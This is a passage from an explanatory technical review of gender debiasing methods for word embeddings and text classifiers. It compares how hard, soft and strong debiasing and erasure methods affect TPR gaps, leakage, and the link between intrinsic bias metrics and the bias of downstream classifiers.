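The theory also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vectors. This isn't true in Bias in Bios, where 91% of the nurses are women. Simai and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by simulating an attribute that depended increasingly on one of three hidden variables. As the dependence grew, leakage stayed at chance, but the codes gradually lost information about that variable while keeping information about the other two.

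### Low leakage and small group gaps

Preventing an attacker from predicting gender is a different goal from giving male and female surgeons the same chance of correct classification. The LEACE experiment shows this most directly. The frozen and refitted classifiers used the same erased vectors, so leakage was identical, but one had a gap of 0.084 and the other 0.158.

Saillenfest and Lemberger compare erasure methods on Bias in Bios. The earlier methods FaRM and KRaM transform the vectors with a neural network.

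| | Gender recovered | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 99.4% | 79.5% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 53.4% | 0.066 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |

Every method cut leakage sharply and roughly halved the gap, but the one with the lowest leakage had the widest remaining gap. The same thing happened when the methods erased race from tweets. KRaM left a leakage of 53.7% and a gap of 0.066, while LEOPARD with 15 dimensions left 56.8% and 0.042.

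Some of the narrowing of the gap on Bias in Bios probably comes from lost accuracy. A classifier that labelled everyone a professor would have no gap and would be right 30% of the time. The frozen classifier in the LEACE experiment had a gap of 0.084 at 77.3% accuracy, about the same gap as the last row of the table, although LEACE stops only linear attackers. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and started from different gaps, but it provides no evidence that stronger erasure produces smaller gaps.

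Even perfect erasure would not guarantee equal true positive rates. If the vectors were fully independent of gender, every classifier built on them would predict each label at the same rate for women and men (demographic parity). But in Bias in Bios, 9.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men are nurses, so a classifier that predicts "nurse" for 5% of each group can correctly label at most 53% of the female nurses, while it could correctly label all the male ones.

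Simai and colleagues report gaps after erasure for the sentiment of tweets, where their codes gave about 70% accuracy with a gap of about 0.04. For Bias in Bios they report only leakage and accuracy, so it is unknown whether their 74% accuracy comes with a smaller gap between male and female surgeons.

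## How debiased embeddings can make gender easier to read

Erasure methods try to remove gender from the whole representation. Hard debiasing removes the gender component from words like *nurse* and *engineer* but deliberately leaves it in *he* and *she*. Prost and colleagues tested its effect on a classifier that predicts occupations from biographies, which are full of pronouns. Hard debiasing widened the gap between women's and men's true positive rates, while removing the gender component from every word, including pronouns, narrowed it.

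### Four versions of the same input

Prost and colleagues modeled their classifier on the neural network that De-Arteaga and colleagues built for Bias in Bios. The classifier represents each word as a GloVe vector of 100 numbers, scaled to length 1. A recurrent network processes the words in both directions and updates a running summary at each one. An attention layer combines these summaries into a weighted average, with more weight on the words that help most with the prediction, and two further layers turn the average into 28 occupation scores. Prost and colleagues trained on 70% of the biographies and split the rest equally between tuning and testing. They kept the word vectors fixed, so training could not undo the debiasing in the vectors themselves.

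They compared four inputs:

- the original GloVe vectors
- the original vectors with scrubbed text, from which they deleted pronouns, titles such as *Mr* and *Mrs*, and the gendered word pairs of the 2016 debiasing paper
- hard-debiased vectors, with a single gender direction
- strongly debiased vectors, for which they ran the same procedure but counted every word in the vocabulary as neutral.

In the last version *he* and *she* lose their gender components too, and equalizing then gives both words the same vector.

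After training, they froze each network and trained a separate logistic classifier to predict the person's gender from the last layer before the occupation scores. The final column gives this classifier's accuracy.

| Input | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
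| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Always guessing "male" would be right about 54% of the time. Guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right 63% of the time, according to the dataset's counts. Any representation that identifies occupations well unavoidably reveals some information about gender, so 63% is a better baseline than 54%. The 66% accuracy after strong debiasing is not far above it.

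Accounts of this experiment often contain one of two errors. The first is in the paper's text, which says the TPR gap increased by 20% after hard debiasing. The gap rose from 0.091 to 0.119, an increase of 31%. The 20% figure matches the increase in a different measure, the gap in true negative rates (the share of non-members that the classifier correctly rejects), which rose from 0.0031 to 0.0037.

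The second error is attributing the result to soft debiasing. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) make this error in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, and Stańczak (2023) repeats it in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*. Prost and colleagues describe neutralizing and equalizing, which is hard debiasing. Soft debiasing also shrinks the gender components of *he* and *she*, so there is no particular reason to expect it to give the same result.

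### Signal and noise

Prost and colleagues explain the wider gap with a hypothesis about noise. In the original GloVe vectors, the average gender component of a biography was −0.166 for men and −0.138 for women, where negative numbers lie on the *he* side. Every biography had a negative component, which they consider a peculiarity of this dataset. Gender is hard to tell from this component because the values are spread widely relative to the 0.028 difference between the averages, so the two distributions overlap heavily. The shared offset does not add to the difficulty, since a classifier can place its threshold near −0.15 as easily as at zero.

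They then separated the words into neutral and gender-specific ones. The neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography, averaged −0.159 for men and −0.148 for women, again with a lot of overlap. The gender-specific words differed much more clearly, and a threshold at zero separated men from women well.

Prost and colleagues don't give averages for the gender-specific words, but we can work them out approximately. If neutral words make up 95% of the overall average, the other 5% must average

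(−0.166 + 0.95 × 0.159) / 0.05 ≈ −0.30 for men and (−0.138 + 0.95 × 0.148) / 0.05 ≈ +0.05 for women.

So one word in twenty supplies about 0.018 of the 0.028 difference between the genders, and the other nineteen supply about 0.010. These neutral words carry some gender information, but they mostly add variation that depends on what the biography is about.

Hard debiasing sets the gender component of neutral words to zero but keeps that of pronouns, so it removes nearly all of the noise and only a little of the gender signal.

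An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the gender-specific words move a biography's component by +0.02 for a woman and −0.02 for a man, and the neutral words add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best rule guesses "woman" whenever the total is above the midpoint. It is right unless the noise exceeds 0.02 in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is

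Φ(0.02 / 0.03) = Φ(0.67) ≈ 75%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Halving the noise raises the accuracy to 91%. With no noise, the groups separate completely.

A clearer gender signal can widen the TPR gap because it lets a classifier apply the class priors of each gender group. The invented hospital biography from earlier has text that is three times as likely for a surgeon as for a nurse. The table gives its correct probability of "surgeon" when a classifier also has a gender cue of varying reliability.

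| How often the cue is right | Cue indicates a woman | Cue indicates a man |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 68% | 68% |
| 75% | 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 26% | 95% |

With the useless cue, a classifier correctly labels a female surgeon with this biography as a surgeon. With the 75% cue, it rates surgeon and nurse about equally likely, and with the perfect cue, it labels her a nurse. Training favors using the cue because doing so raises average accuracy.

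The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The histograms describe an average over all words, whereas the network's attention layer can put a large weight on *she* and almost none on the surrounding neutral words. Noise from those words should therefore affect the network less than it would affect a classifier that averages. The averaging classifier in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study also fits the hypothesis poorly. Noise from neutral words should have masked the pronouns most in that classifier, yet its predictions changed most often when the researchers swapped the gendered words.

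Gender accuracy also rose by only two points, from 86% to 88%, which is far from complete separation. One reason may be that the network learned to predict occupation and kept gender information only as far as it helped. Equalizing may also explain part of the rise, because it makes *he* and *she* exact mirror images along the gender direction. Prost and colleagues did not test hard debiasing without that step, so their results don't show how much of the rise came from equalizing and how much from removing gender from other words.

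### Why strong debiasing needs both steps

They also tested the steps of strong debiasing separately. One version used only projection, which removes the gender component from every word's vector. Another used only equalization, which replaces both vectors in each word pair with their average.

| | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 81.8% | 0.091 |
| Projection only | 81.5% | 0.103 |
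| Equalizing only | 81.7% | 0.080 |
| Both | 81.7% | 0.069 |

Projection alone fails because *he* and *she* differ in more than one direction. In the three-dimensional example used to illustrate hard debiasing, projecting the pronouns and rescaling them gives (0, 0.14, 0.99) for *he* and (0, 0.35, 0.94) for *she*. These vectors are nearly identical by cosine similarity (0.98). But nearly every biography contains one of the pronouns, and the difference between them is always the same, so a network can learn to give that small difference a large weight and use it as an excellent cue to gender.

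Equalizing alone removes the explicit cue completely, because both pronouns now have the same vector. It doesn't change the neutral words, which still lean slightly towards the gender of the person described. Adding neutralization also removes the part of this indirect cue that lies along the gender direction. Other proxies remain, as do gendered words missing from the list of pairs, which lose only their component along that direction.

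Strong debiasing narrowed the gap about as much as scrubbing did, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.4 for scrubbing. Prost and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to sentence structure. Scrubbing "She graduated from Lehigh University" removes the subject, while strong debiasing keeps the pronoun but makes it gender-neutral.

A second weakness of scrubbing is that a single missed pronoun could have a large effect. When De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their network on scrubbed text and tested it on complete biographies, it gave *she* much more attention than a network trained with the pronouns did, although the word was not in its training data. They attribute this to the embeddings, which let a network generalize to words absent from training. With strongly debiased vectors, a missed pronoun would have no effect, because *she* and *he* are the same input.

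The list of deleted words also matters. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found that deleting pronouns was not enough for BERT. They used BERT's embeddings to find common words in the biographies that were close to *he* and *she*, and deleted the top 75. The ratio between women's and men's true positive rates then moved closer to 1 for every occupation.

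Strong debiasing removes gendered meaning even where it is harmless. *Mother* and *father* become indistinguishable if they are on the list of pairs. A program that works out whom a pronoun refers to could no longer use the gender of *she* in "the king met the queen before she left", and a system translating into French would lack the information it needs for gender agreement. Some later methods try to avoid this. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* describes one that removes gender from stereotyped words but keeps it in words that are feminine or masculine without being discriminatory. This is better for a general-purpose embedding, but it also keeps the clear gender signal that caused problems in occupation prediction. Strongly debiased vectors make most sense in a system built for a single task where gender should never count.

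### How far the result holds

These results come from one dataset and one architecture. Prost and colleagues tuned the network's settings for the original vectors and reused those settings for the edited ones. They report a single value for each condition, without error bars.

We can estimate part of the missing uncertainty from the size of the groups. A 15% test set contains only about 20 female rappers and 32 female DJs. Even if the underlying true positive rate were 75% for everyone, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.03, because the average ignores the sign of each gap and random differences can't cancel out. The average would also vary by roughly 0.005 to 0.009 from one test set to another. Given that variation, scrubbing and strong debiasing are tied, and the increase to 0.103 from projection alone could be due to chance. The increase to 0.119 from hard debiasing and the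 loss of accuracy from scrubbing are probably both too large for sampling error in the test set to explain. Neither estimate includes the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

That variation can be large. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) drew 50 random samples of Bias in Bios at each of four sizes and trained a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) on each sample. With samples of 10,000 or 20,000 biographies, the TPR gap for surgeons sometimes changed sign from one sample to the next. Prost and colleagues had far more data, so their averages should be steadier, but those averages give rare occupations the same weight as common ones.

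Jourdan and colleagues also removed explicit gender from the text by changing every first name to *Camille* and using the same gender's pronouns for everyone, which keeps the sentences intact. In samples of 120,000, the gap for surgeons, which had disadvantaged women, shrank, while the gap for physicians, which had already favoured women, grew. Removing gender words helped women in both occupations, so whether it counts as debiasing depends on which group the gap originally favoured.

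Nobody seems to have rerun the four-way comparison, either with repeated training or on a newer model. The closest experiments test other kinds of debiasing, and show that some can make gender easier to extract. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Bias in Bios ten times for each method. Their measure of extractability, compression, is higher when a classifier can learn gender from the representation with less effort. Compression was 4.12 without debiasing and 1.70 with scrubbed text, but 8.52 when they repeated biographies of the rarer gender until each occupation was balanced. A second model, DeBERTa, showed the same trends.

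Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, similarly found that debiasing sometimes increased the gender information inside BERT-type models even as their outputs became less biased. The same pattern has been found for a bias unrelated to gender. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another without using the shortcut of checking whether they share the same words. With one training method, accuracy on cases designed to defeat the shortcut rose from 39% to 74%, while compression for the shortcut rose from 3.2 to 4.9.

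These studies make the 2019 result less surprising, but none of them tests its mechanism. They changed the training data or the training objective instead of removing gender from the neutral words while leaving the pronouns alone. The one experiment that bears on noise gives mild evidence against the idea that noise in the word vectors masks gender. Baksi and colleagues added random noise to every number in BERT's embedding table before fine-tuning. If the noise masked gender, the gender differences in BERT's occupation predictions should have shrunk, but they hardly changed. However, fine-tuning adjusts the whole model, which may have learned to compensate for the noise, whereas Prost and colleagues kept their vectors fixed.

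Current language models can pick up gender cues without a static embedding table. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) put different first names into the same 270 biographies for each occupation and asked Llama-3.1-8B for the person's job. The model recognized pastors more often when the names were masculine, and dietitians less often. Attempts to correct such models can also backfire. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Prefix Prompting raised Llama-3.1's TPR gap on Bias in Bios from 6.05 to 7.30 percentage points. Another method, DDP, lowered the gap to 5.72 but raised the root mean square over occupations from 28.5 to 30.4.

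The case for strong debiasing has better support than the explanation of why hard debiasing fails. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender from fastText representations of whole biographies, including their pronouns. INLP reduced the root-mean-square TPR gap from 0.172 to 0.103 and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, while a single projection reduced the gap to 0.092 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

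The nearest equivalent in a large language model comes from Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender and asked whether to interview the candidate. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, the models favoured women and Black candidates even when told not to discriminate, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Karvonen and Marks then computed a direction for each attribute at every layer from the difference between group averages, and edited each incoming vector's component along it. This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in all cases and usually below 1%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1 to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

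They set the component to the midpoint between the two groups. Strong debiasing sets it to zero, which in preliminary tests had left Gemma-3 unable to give any valid answers.

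## Whether lower bias scores in embeddings mean fairer classifiers

Hard debiasing lowers an embedding's direct bias to almost zero, yet it widened the gap between women and men in Prost and colleagues' occupation classifier. Other researchers have tested whether lower bias scores produce fairer applications, using more tasks and embeddings. They distinguish intrinsic metrics, such as WEAT, which are computed from the vectors alone, from extrinsic metrics, which measure the difference in how well an application works for two groups. Lower intrinsic scores have accompanied fairer results mainly when the score used the same words that decided the application's output.

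### Many embeddings, two applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study confirming that less bias in embeddings means less bias in applications, an assumption that work on debiasing depends on. They counted 34 papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences.

To test it, they needed embeddings with many levels of bias, so they added bias as well as removing it. One method changes the training text. Deleting some stereotypical sentences, such as those about female housekeepers, reduces bias, and deleting anti-stereotypical ones increases it. The other method, Attract-Repel, changes finished vectors, moving *she* away from *housekeeper* and towards *analyst* to reduce bias, or the reverse to increase it. They applied both methods to word2vec and to fastText, which builds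 a word's vector partly from the letter sequences inside it. For each version, they computed WEAT, froze the vectors and trained an application on them.

The first application was coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Bias here is how much better the system performs when the pronoun matches the stereotype for the job. The second application was hate speech detection in English and Spanish. Its bias is the difference in performance between groups of targets.

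Across hundreds of trained models, bias scores in embeddings had no general relationship with bias in the classifiers that used them. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with coreference bias for word2vec and no significant correlation for fastText. In English hate speech detection, a lower WEAT score went with a smaller gap in true positive rates when the researchers had edited the finished vectors, but with a larger gap when they had edited the text. These two trends cancelled out in the combined data. The Spanish data had no overall positive correlation for gender or for migrants.

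The choice of embedding algorithm affected the gender gap in the English detector's precision (the share of flagged posts that really are hate speech) even without debiasing. With unedited fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women. With unedited word2vec vectors, it was 4 points lower for hate aimed at men.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately left out hard debiasing. They expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing how the application behaves, because it hardly changes which words are neighbours. Their results are therefore evidence about WEAT but don't directly test hard debiasing.

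Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two kinds of metric in the 2020 study had measured different biases. The study's WEAT tests compared career with family, mathematics with the arts, and science with the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs. Katô and Miyao repeated the study with 45 embeddings and took the WEAT words from each application's data. For coreference, these were the stereotyped jobs in WinoBias and four pronouns. For hate speech, they were words typical of hateful tweets, harmless tweets and each group. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the application's bias.

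| Source of the WEAT words | Coreference | Hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| The application's own data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.33 |
| Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching the words produced a strong correlation for coreference, where there had been none, but made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech. WinoBias, by contrast, tests which job a system links to *he* or *she*, and WEAT measures nearly the same thing when it uses those words.

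The researchers also edited the embeddings differently in the two rows, moving the job words themselves in the first and words for mathematics, science, family and similar topics in the second. Moving the second set of words may have barely affected how the system treated physicians and secretaries. The strong correlation therefore shows both that moving the right words changes coreference bias and that WEAT with the right words detects the change.

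*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence in language models. Compression, which measures how easily a classifier can extract gender from a model's representations, had correlated strongly with application bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When compression was computed on WinoBias and the application was tested on other data, compression accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in application bias (r² = 0.025).

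### Hard and soft debiasing in a hate speech detector

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the two standard debiasing methods in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*. They used 300-dimensional vectors from word2vec (trained on Google News), fastText and GloVe. They debiased each set for gender and, separately, for race, using the multi-group version of the methods with λ = 0.2 for soft debiasing. They then trained bidirectional GRUs, a type of recurrent network, with the frozen vectors as input. Training one for each of the five versions of the three embeddings on each of two datasets gave 30 classifiers.

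The first dataset has 83,077 English tweets, 37% of them hate speech, with labels for the author's gender and race. Half of the authors are women and half are non-white. This dataset can show author bias, where the detector wrongly flags harmless posts by some groups more often than others. The second dataset has 44,671 English posts, 56% of them offensive, with labels for the group each one targets. It can show target bias, where the detector misses more of the hate aimed at some groups than at others.

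They scored each embedding in three ways. One was MAC, the average cosine distance between group words and neutral words, where a score of 1 counts as fair. For gender, they used seven male and seven female words, and the neutral words were *chair*, *house*, *supervisor*, *secretary*, *loud* and *weak*. For race, they had only two words per group, such as *black* and *Africa*.

Analogy bias (BA) measures how parallel the difference vector from *he* to *doctor* is to the one from *she* to *nurse*. It is the cosine between the two vectors, averaged over all such combinations, and 0 counts as fair. The third score, computed only for gender, compares a word's average cosine distance from positive sentiment words with its average distance from negative ones, and 0 is neutral.

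| | MAC, gender | MAC, race | BA, gender | BA, race | Sentiment, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, original | 0.813 | 0.946 | 0.147 | 0.493 | −0.016 |
| Word2vec, hard | 0.823 | 0.945 | 0.139 | 0.440 | −0.015 |
| Word2vec, soft | 0.896 | 0.964 | 0.212 | 0.509 | 0.010 |
| FastText, original | 0.592 | 0.725 | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.010 |
| FastText, hard | 0.767 | 0.724 | 0.220 | 0.456 | 0.011 |
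| FastText, soft | 0.695 | 0.837 | 0.220 | 0.365 | 0.012 |
| GloVe, original | 0.803 | 0.911 | 0.095 | 0.402 | 0.038 |
| GloVe, hard | 0.840 | 0.913 | 0.099 | 0.291 | 0.028 |
| GloVe, soft | 0.817 | 0.958 | 0.122 | 0.218 | 0.033 |

Soft debiasing improved MAC in all six cases but worsened analogy bias in three. For gender in word2vec, MAC improved from 0.813 to 0.896 while analogy bias worsened from 0.147 to 0.212. Hard debiasing improved analogy bias in five of six cases and slightly worsened MAC in two, both for race. In six of the twelve comparisons, one score improved while the other worsened, although in three of those six, one of the changes was 0.004 or less.

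The formulas help to explain the disagreement. Write m, d, f and n for the vectors of *he*, *doctor*, *she* and *nurse*, all of length 1. The analogy bias of these four words is

cos(m − d, f − n) = (m·f + d·n − m·n − f·d) / (‖m − d‖ ‖f − n‖).

Now suppose there is no stereotype at all, so that both pronouns have the same cosine c with both jobs. The expression becomes

(m·f + d·n − 2c) / (2 − 2c).

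If m·f and d·n add up to 0.6 and c falls from 0.19 to 0.10, analogy bias rises from 0.14 to 0.22. With these four words, MAC is 1 − c, so it rises from 0.81 to 0.90. These invented numbers nearly reproduce the changes in soft-debiased word2vec, even though *he* and *she* are equally close to *doctor* and *nurse* throughout. Both scores depend on how close gendered words are to other words in general, but the same fall in closeness improves MAC and worsens analogy bias.

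### What happened to the detector's errors

Sun and colleagues used logistic regression to compare the detectors' errors between groups. A coefficient is a difference in log-odds, so +0.10 means the odds of an error are about 10% higher than for the reference group (men or white people). In the tables below, the first column of numbers gives the difference between groups before debiasing, and the other two show how much each method changed it. The first table covers false positives, the harmless posts that the detector flags.

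| Author group and embedding | Original difference | Change, hard | Change, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, word2vec | −0.02 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Women, fastText | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| Women, GloVe | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Non-white, word2vec | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Non-white, fastText | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Non-white, GloVe | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

In five of the six comparisons, the original detectors flagged fewer harmless posts by the minority group than by the other group, so there was little author bias of the expected kind to remove. Sun and colleagues write that hard debiasing reduced false positives for women relative to men, but their table shows an increase with two embeddings and no change with the third. The largest change, +0.25 for women after soft debiasing of fastText, has a p-value of 0.07, and they call none of the other changes significant.

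The original detectors also missed less of the hate speech written by non-white authors, a significant difference. Debiasing changed the differences between author groups by about 0.05 at most. The next table shows false negatives (offensive posts that the detector misses) by target.

| Target group and embedding | Original difference | Change, hard | Change, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, word2vec | −0.42 | +0.68 | +0.70 |
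| Women, fastText | +0.26 | +0.42 | −0.10 |
| Women, GloVe | +0.54 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Black, word2vec | −0.84 | −0.39 | −0.29 |
| Black, fastText | −0.83 | +0.92 | −0.71 |
| Black, GloVe | −0.43 | −0.52 | −1.20 |
| Asian, word2vec | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.41 |
| Asian, fastText | +0.42 | +0.72 | −0.83 |
| Asian, GloVe | −0.79 | +0.47 | −0.59 |

Soft debiasing reduced misses for the minority group in eight of the nine cases, and hard debiasing increased them in five. Only the two changes in the first row are significant (p = 0.041 for hard debiasing and 0.042 for soft), and both are for the worse. With the original word2vec vectors, the odds of missing a post that attacked women were 34% lower than the odds of missing one that attacked men. After debiasing they were about 30% higher, although that difference is not itself significant.

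Even these two results are weak evidence. The regressions estimate 42 changes, so about two would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The race comparisons are especially noisy because only 660 of the target labels refer to white people, so a 15% test set would contain only about 100 of them. F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate, were steadier, and none changed by more than 0.023.

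Sun and colleagues conclude that the embedding scores reliably predict target bias in these errors, but not author bias. On the target dataset, better MAC and analogy scores were associated with fewer misses for hate against Black and Asian people, relative to hate against white people. Neither score was significantly related to misses for hate against women, but the sentiment score was.

The evidence doesn't support such a confident conclusion. Each relation is based on only nine embeddings, three originals and two debiased versions of each. All the posts a detector classifies share the score of its embedding, so the p-values are too small if the regression treated posts as independent observations. The paper also contradicts itself on the author dataset, reporting no significant association and then describing several.

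Sun and colleagues report that soft-debiased word2vec had the largest improvement in the sentiment score for women, but the detector using it was one of two that missed significantly more hate against women. They inspected posts that this detector newly labelled offensive and found sexist ones among them, such as a remark excusing someone for being a girl. But they chose only posts whose label had changed to offensive, so the examples can't show how many sexist posts the detector stopped catching.

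Sun and colleagues also describe two studies from 2023 with mixed results. Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore found that hard and soft debiasing could reduce one kind of bias in an embedding while strengthening stereotypes. Şahinuç and colleagues found that hard debiasing improved hate speech detection in Turkish but worsened it in English. They also found that hard-debiased fastText vectors increased gender bias in the detector.

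### Why the two kinds of score come apart

A classifier learns its own weights after the debiasing is done. In a linear classifier, the average difference in score between women and men is

w·(x̄_women − x̄_men),

where w is the weight vector and the x̄ terms are the groups' average document vectors. An intrinsic metric can measure only differences between vectors. If debiasing halves a difference and training doubles the weight on it, the classifier treats the two groups exactly as before.

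Soft debiasing is especially easy to undo. It multiplies every word vector by one matrix T, and if T has an inverse, the weights w′ = (T⁻¹)ᵀw give

w′·(Tx) = w·x.

A classifier trained on the edited vectors can therefore make every prediction it could have made from the originals. The same is true of a GRU, because it multiplies each word vector by matrices. The final rescaling of each vector to length 1 makes the equivalence inexact. Training can find the weights that undo the edit, but it may not.

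Orgad and colleagues provide direct evidence that the final layer affects a classifier's bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women was 0.32, compared with 0.76 for a model trained on the original data. They then froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The correlation rose to 0.70, although the representations had not changed. In a separate test, they used balanced data to train only a final layer on top of a RoBERTa model that they had not fine-tuned. The correlation was 0.15, although they had not debiased the representations.

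The same experiments show that some internal measures correlate more strongly with performance gaps than others. For coreference, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, while CEAT, a version of WEAT for contextual models, accounted for 25%. For occupation prediction, compression accounted for 5% of the variation in the total TPR gap before the final layer was retrained and 45% afterwards. Compression was therefore a better indicator of the bias a new final layer could learn than of the current classifier's bias.

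Correcting the classifier can also affect words that editing the embedding misses. In *Bias in word embeddings*, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020) trained German GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and on social media posts about six political parties. They then trained a linear support vector machine to label words as positive or negative, and tested it on first names typical of nine nationalities or regions. Names should have no sentiment, but the classifier rated German names positively and foreign ones negatively.

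Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tried two ways to reduce bias: removing the sentiment component from words that ought to be neutral, and adjusting the classifier's boundary after training. Both reduced the bias, but correcting the classifier worked much better. They explain that the classifier learns further associations between vectors that the edit to the embedding doesn't cover.

Simple algebra shows one advantage of working on the classifier. Subtracting a direction g from the weights of a linear classifier has the same effect as subtracting it from every input:

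(w − (w·g)g)·x = w·(x − (x·g)g).

This approach needs no list of neutral words. It also happens after training, so the classifier can't increase its weights on proxies the way the refitted classifier did in the LEACE experiment.

The task data also introduce their own associations. Sun and colleagues cite a hate speech dataset in which *commentator* became a sign of hate speech because its compilers had sampled posts about football. A detector trained on that dataset would learn the association using any embedding that distinguishes *commentator* from other words. Annotators also often mistake African-American English for hate speech, as Katô and Miyao note, and debiasing the vectors doesn't correct their labels.

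Each intrinsic metric measures only a small part of an embedding's geometry. In Sun and colleagues' study, MAC for gender depends on six neutral words, none of which has much to do with hate speech. Kresin and colleagues found that the best amount of debiasing depends on the metric and the embedding, so a setting chosen to optimize one score may be wrong for another. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of context-dependent measurements.

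Debiasing can leave much of the gender bias in embeddings in place, as a Swedish experiment showed without training a classifier. In *Gender Bias in Pretrained Swedish Embeddings* (2019), Sahlgren and Olsson used cosine similarity to match the 100 most common female and 100 most common male first names with typically female and typically male occupations in four models, before and after hard debiasing. In word2vec, 99% of the female names were closer on average to the male occupations before debiasing, and 95% were afterwards. In ELMo, an early contextual model, the share of female names closer to the female occupations rose from 51% to 74%, so the matches became more stereotypical.

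This is a poor test of gender stereotypes, since word2vec also placed 91% of the male names closer to the male occupations. Something other than gender evidently dominated the similarities. Sahlgren and Olsson also skipped equalizing, and they describe subtracting the mean of the pair differences before computing the gender direction, which would remove most of that direction. However, the procedure removed a good deal of gender information, since only 42 of word2vec's 150 top analogies remained afterward and many pairs of first names disappeared. The occupations matched to each name barely changed because they depended on the rest of the vector.

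### Where editing the vectors helped

Coreference resolution gives the clearest case for correcting embeddings. When Katô and Miyao edited the vectors for the jobs in WinoBias, systems built on the less biased vectors treated stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences more alike. This correlation was 0.83 to 0.91 and held for both word2vec and fastText, although the 2020 study had found no relationship for fastText. The system has to link a pronoun to a job, so the distance between those two words directly affects its answer.

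In a second case, strong debiasing narrowed the TPR gap in Prost and colleagues' occupation classifier. Editing the embedding also reduced bias in the German sentiment classifier, but less than correcting the classifier did. Soft debiasing's eight improvements out of nine in the hate speech detector might be another example, but distinguishing them from noise would require a larger test with repeated training runs.

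Editing a shared embedding is useful because one correction can serve several applications whose developers have no labels for gender or race. But without those labels, the developers can't measure errors by group, so they can't tell whether the edit has helped. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT instead of testing the application, even for coreference, where WEAT predicted bias best. When the WEAT score was zero, the coreference F1 score was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones.

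## How debiasing changes the distribution of predicted labels

Debiasing can change how often a classifier outputs each label, and error gaps alone don't measure this change. If a classifier keeps its old weights, it may predict *nurse* more often for everybody, because debiasing removes the documents' average gender component from its scores. A classifier that can no longer infer gender has to treat women and men as one population, which changes how often each group receives the label. Few studies have counted predicted labels before and after debiasing word vectors. Most of what is known comes from algebra and experiments on language models or tabular data, such as census records and loan applications.

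### A shift in everyone's score

Suppose someone trains a linear classifier on the original vectors and then feeds it projected ones. Each document vector x becomes x − (x·g)g, so the score of label k changes by −(wₖ·g)(x·g). Averaged over all documents, the change is

−(wₖ·g) E[x·g],

where E[x·g] is the average gender component. It would be zero if documents leaning towards *she* balanced those leaning towards *he*, but in Prost and colleagues' biographies the average was about −0.15.

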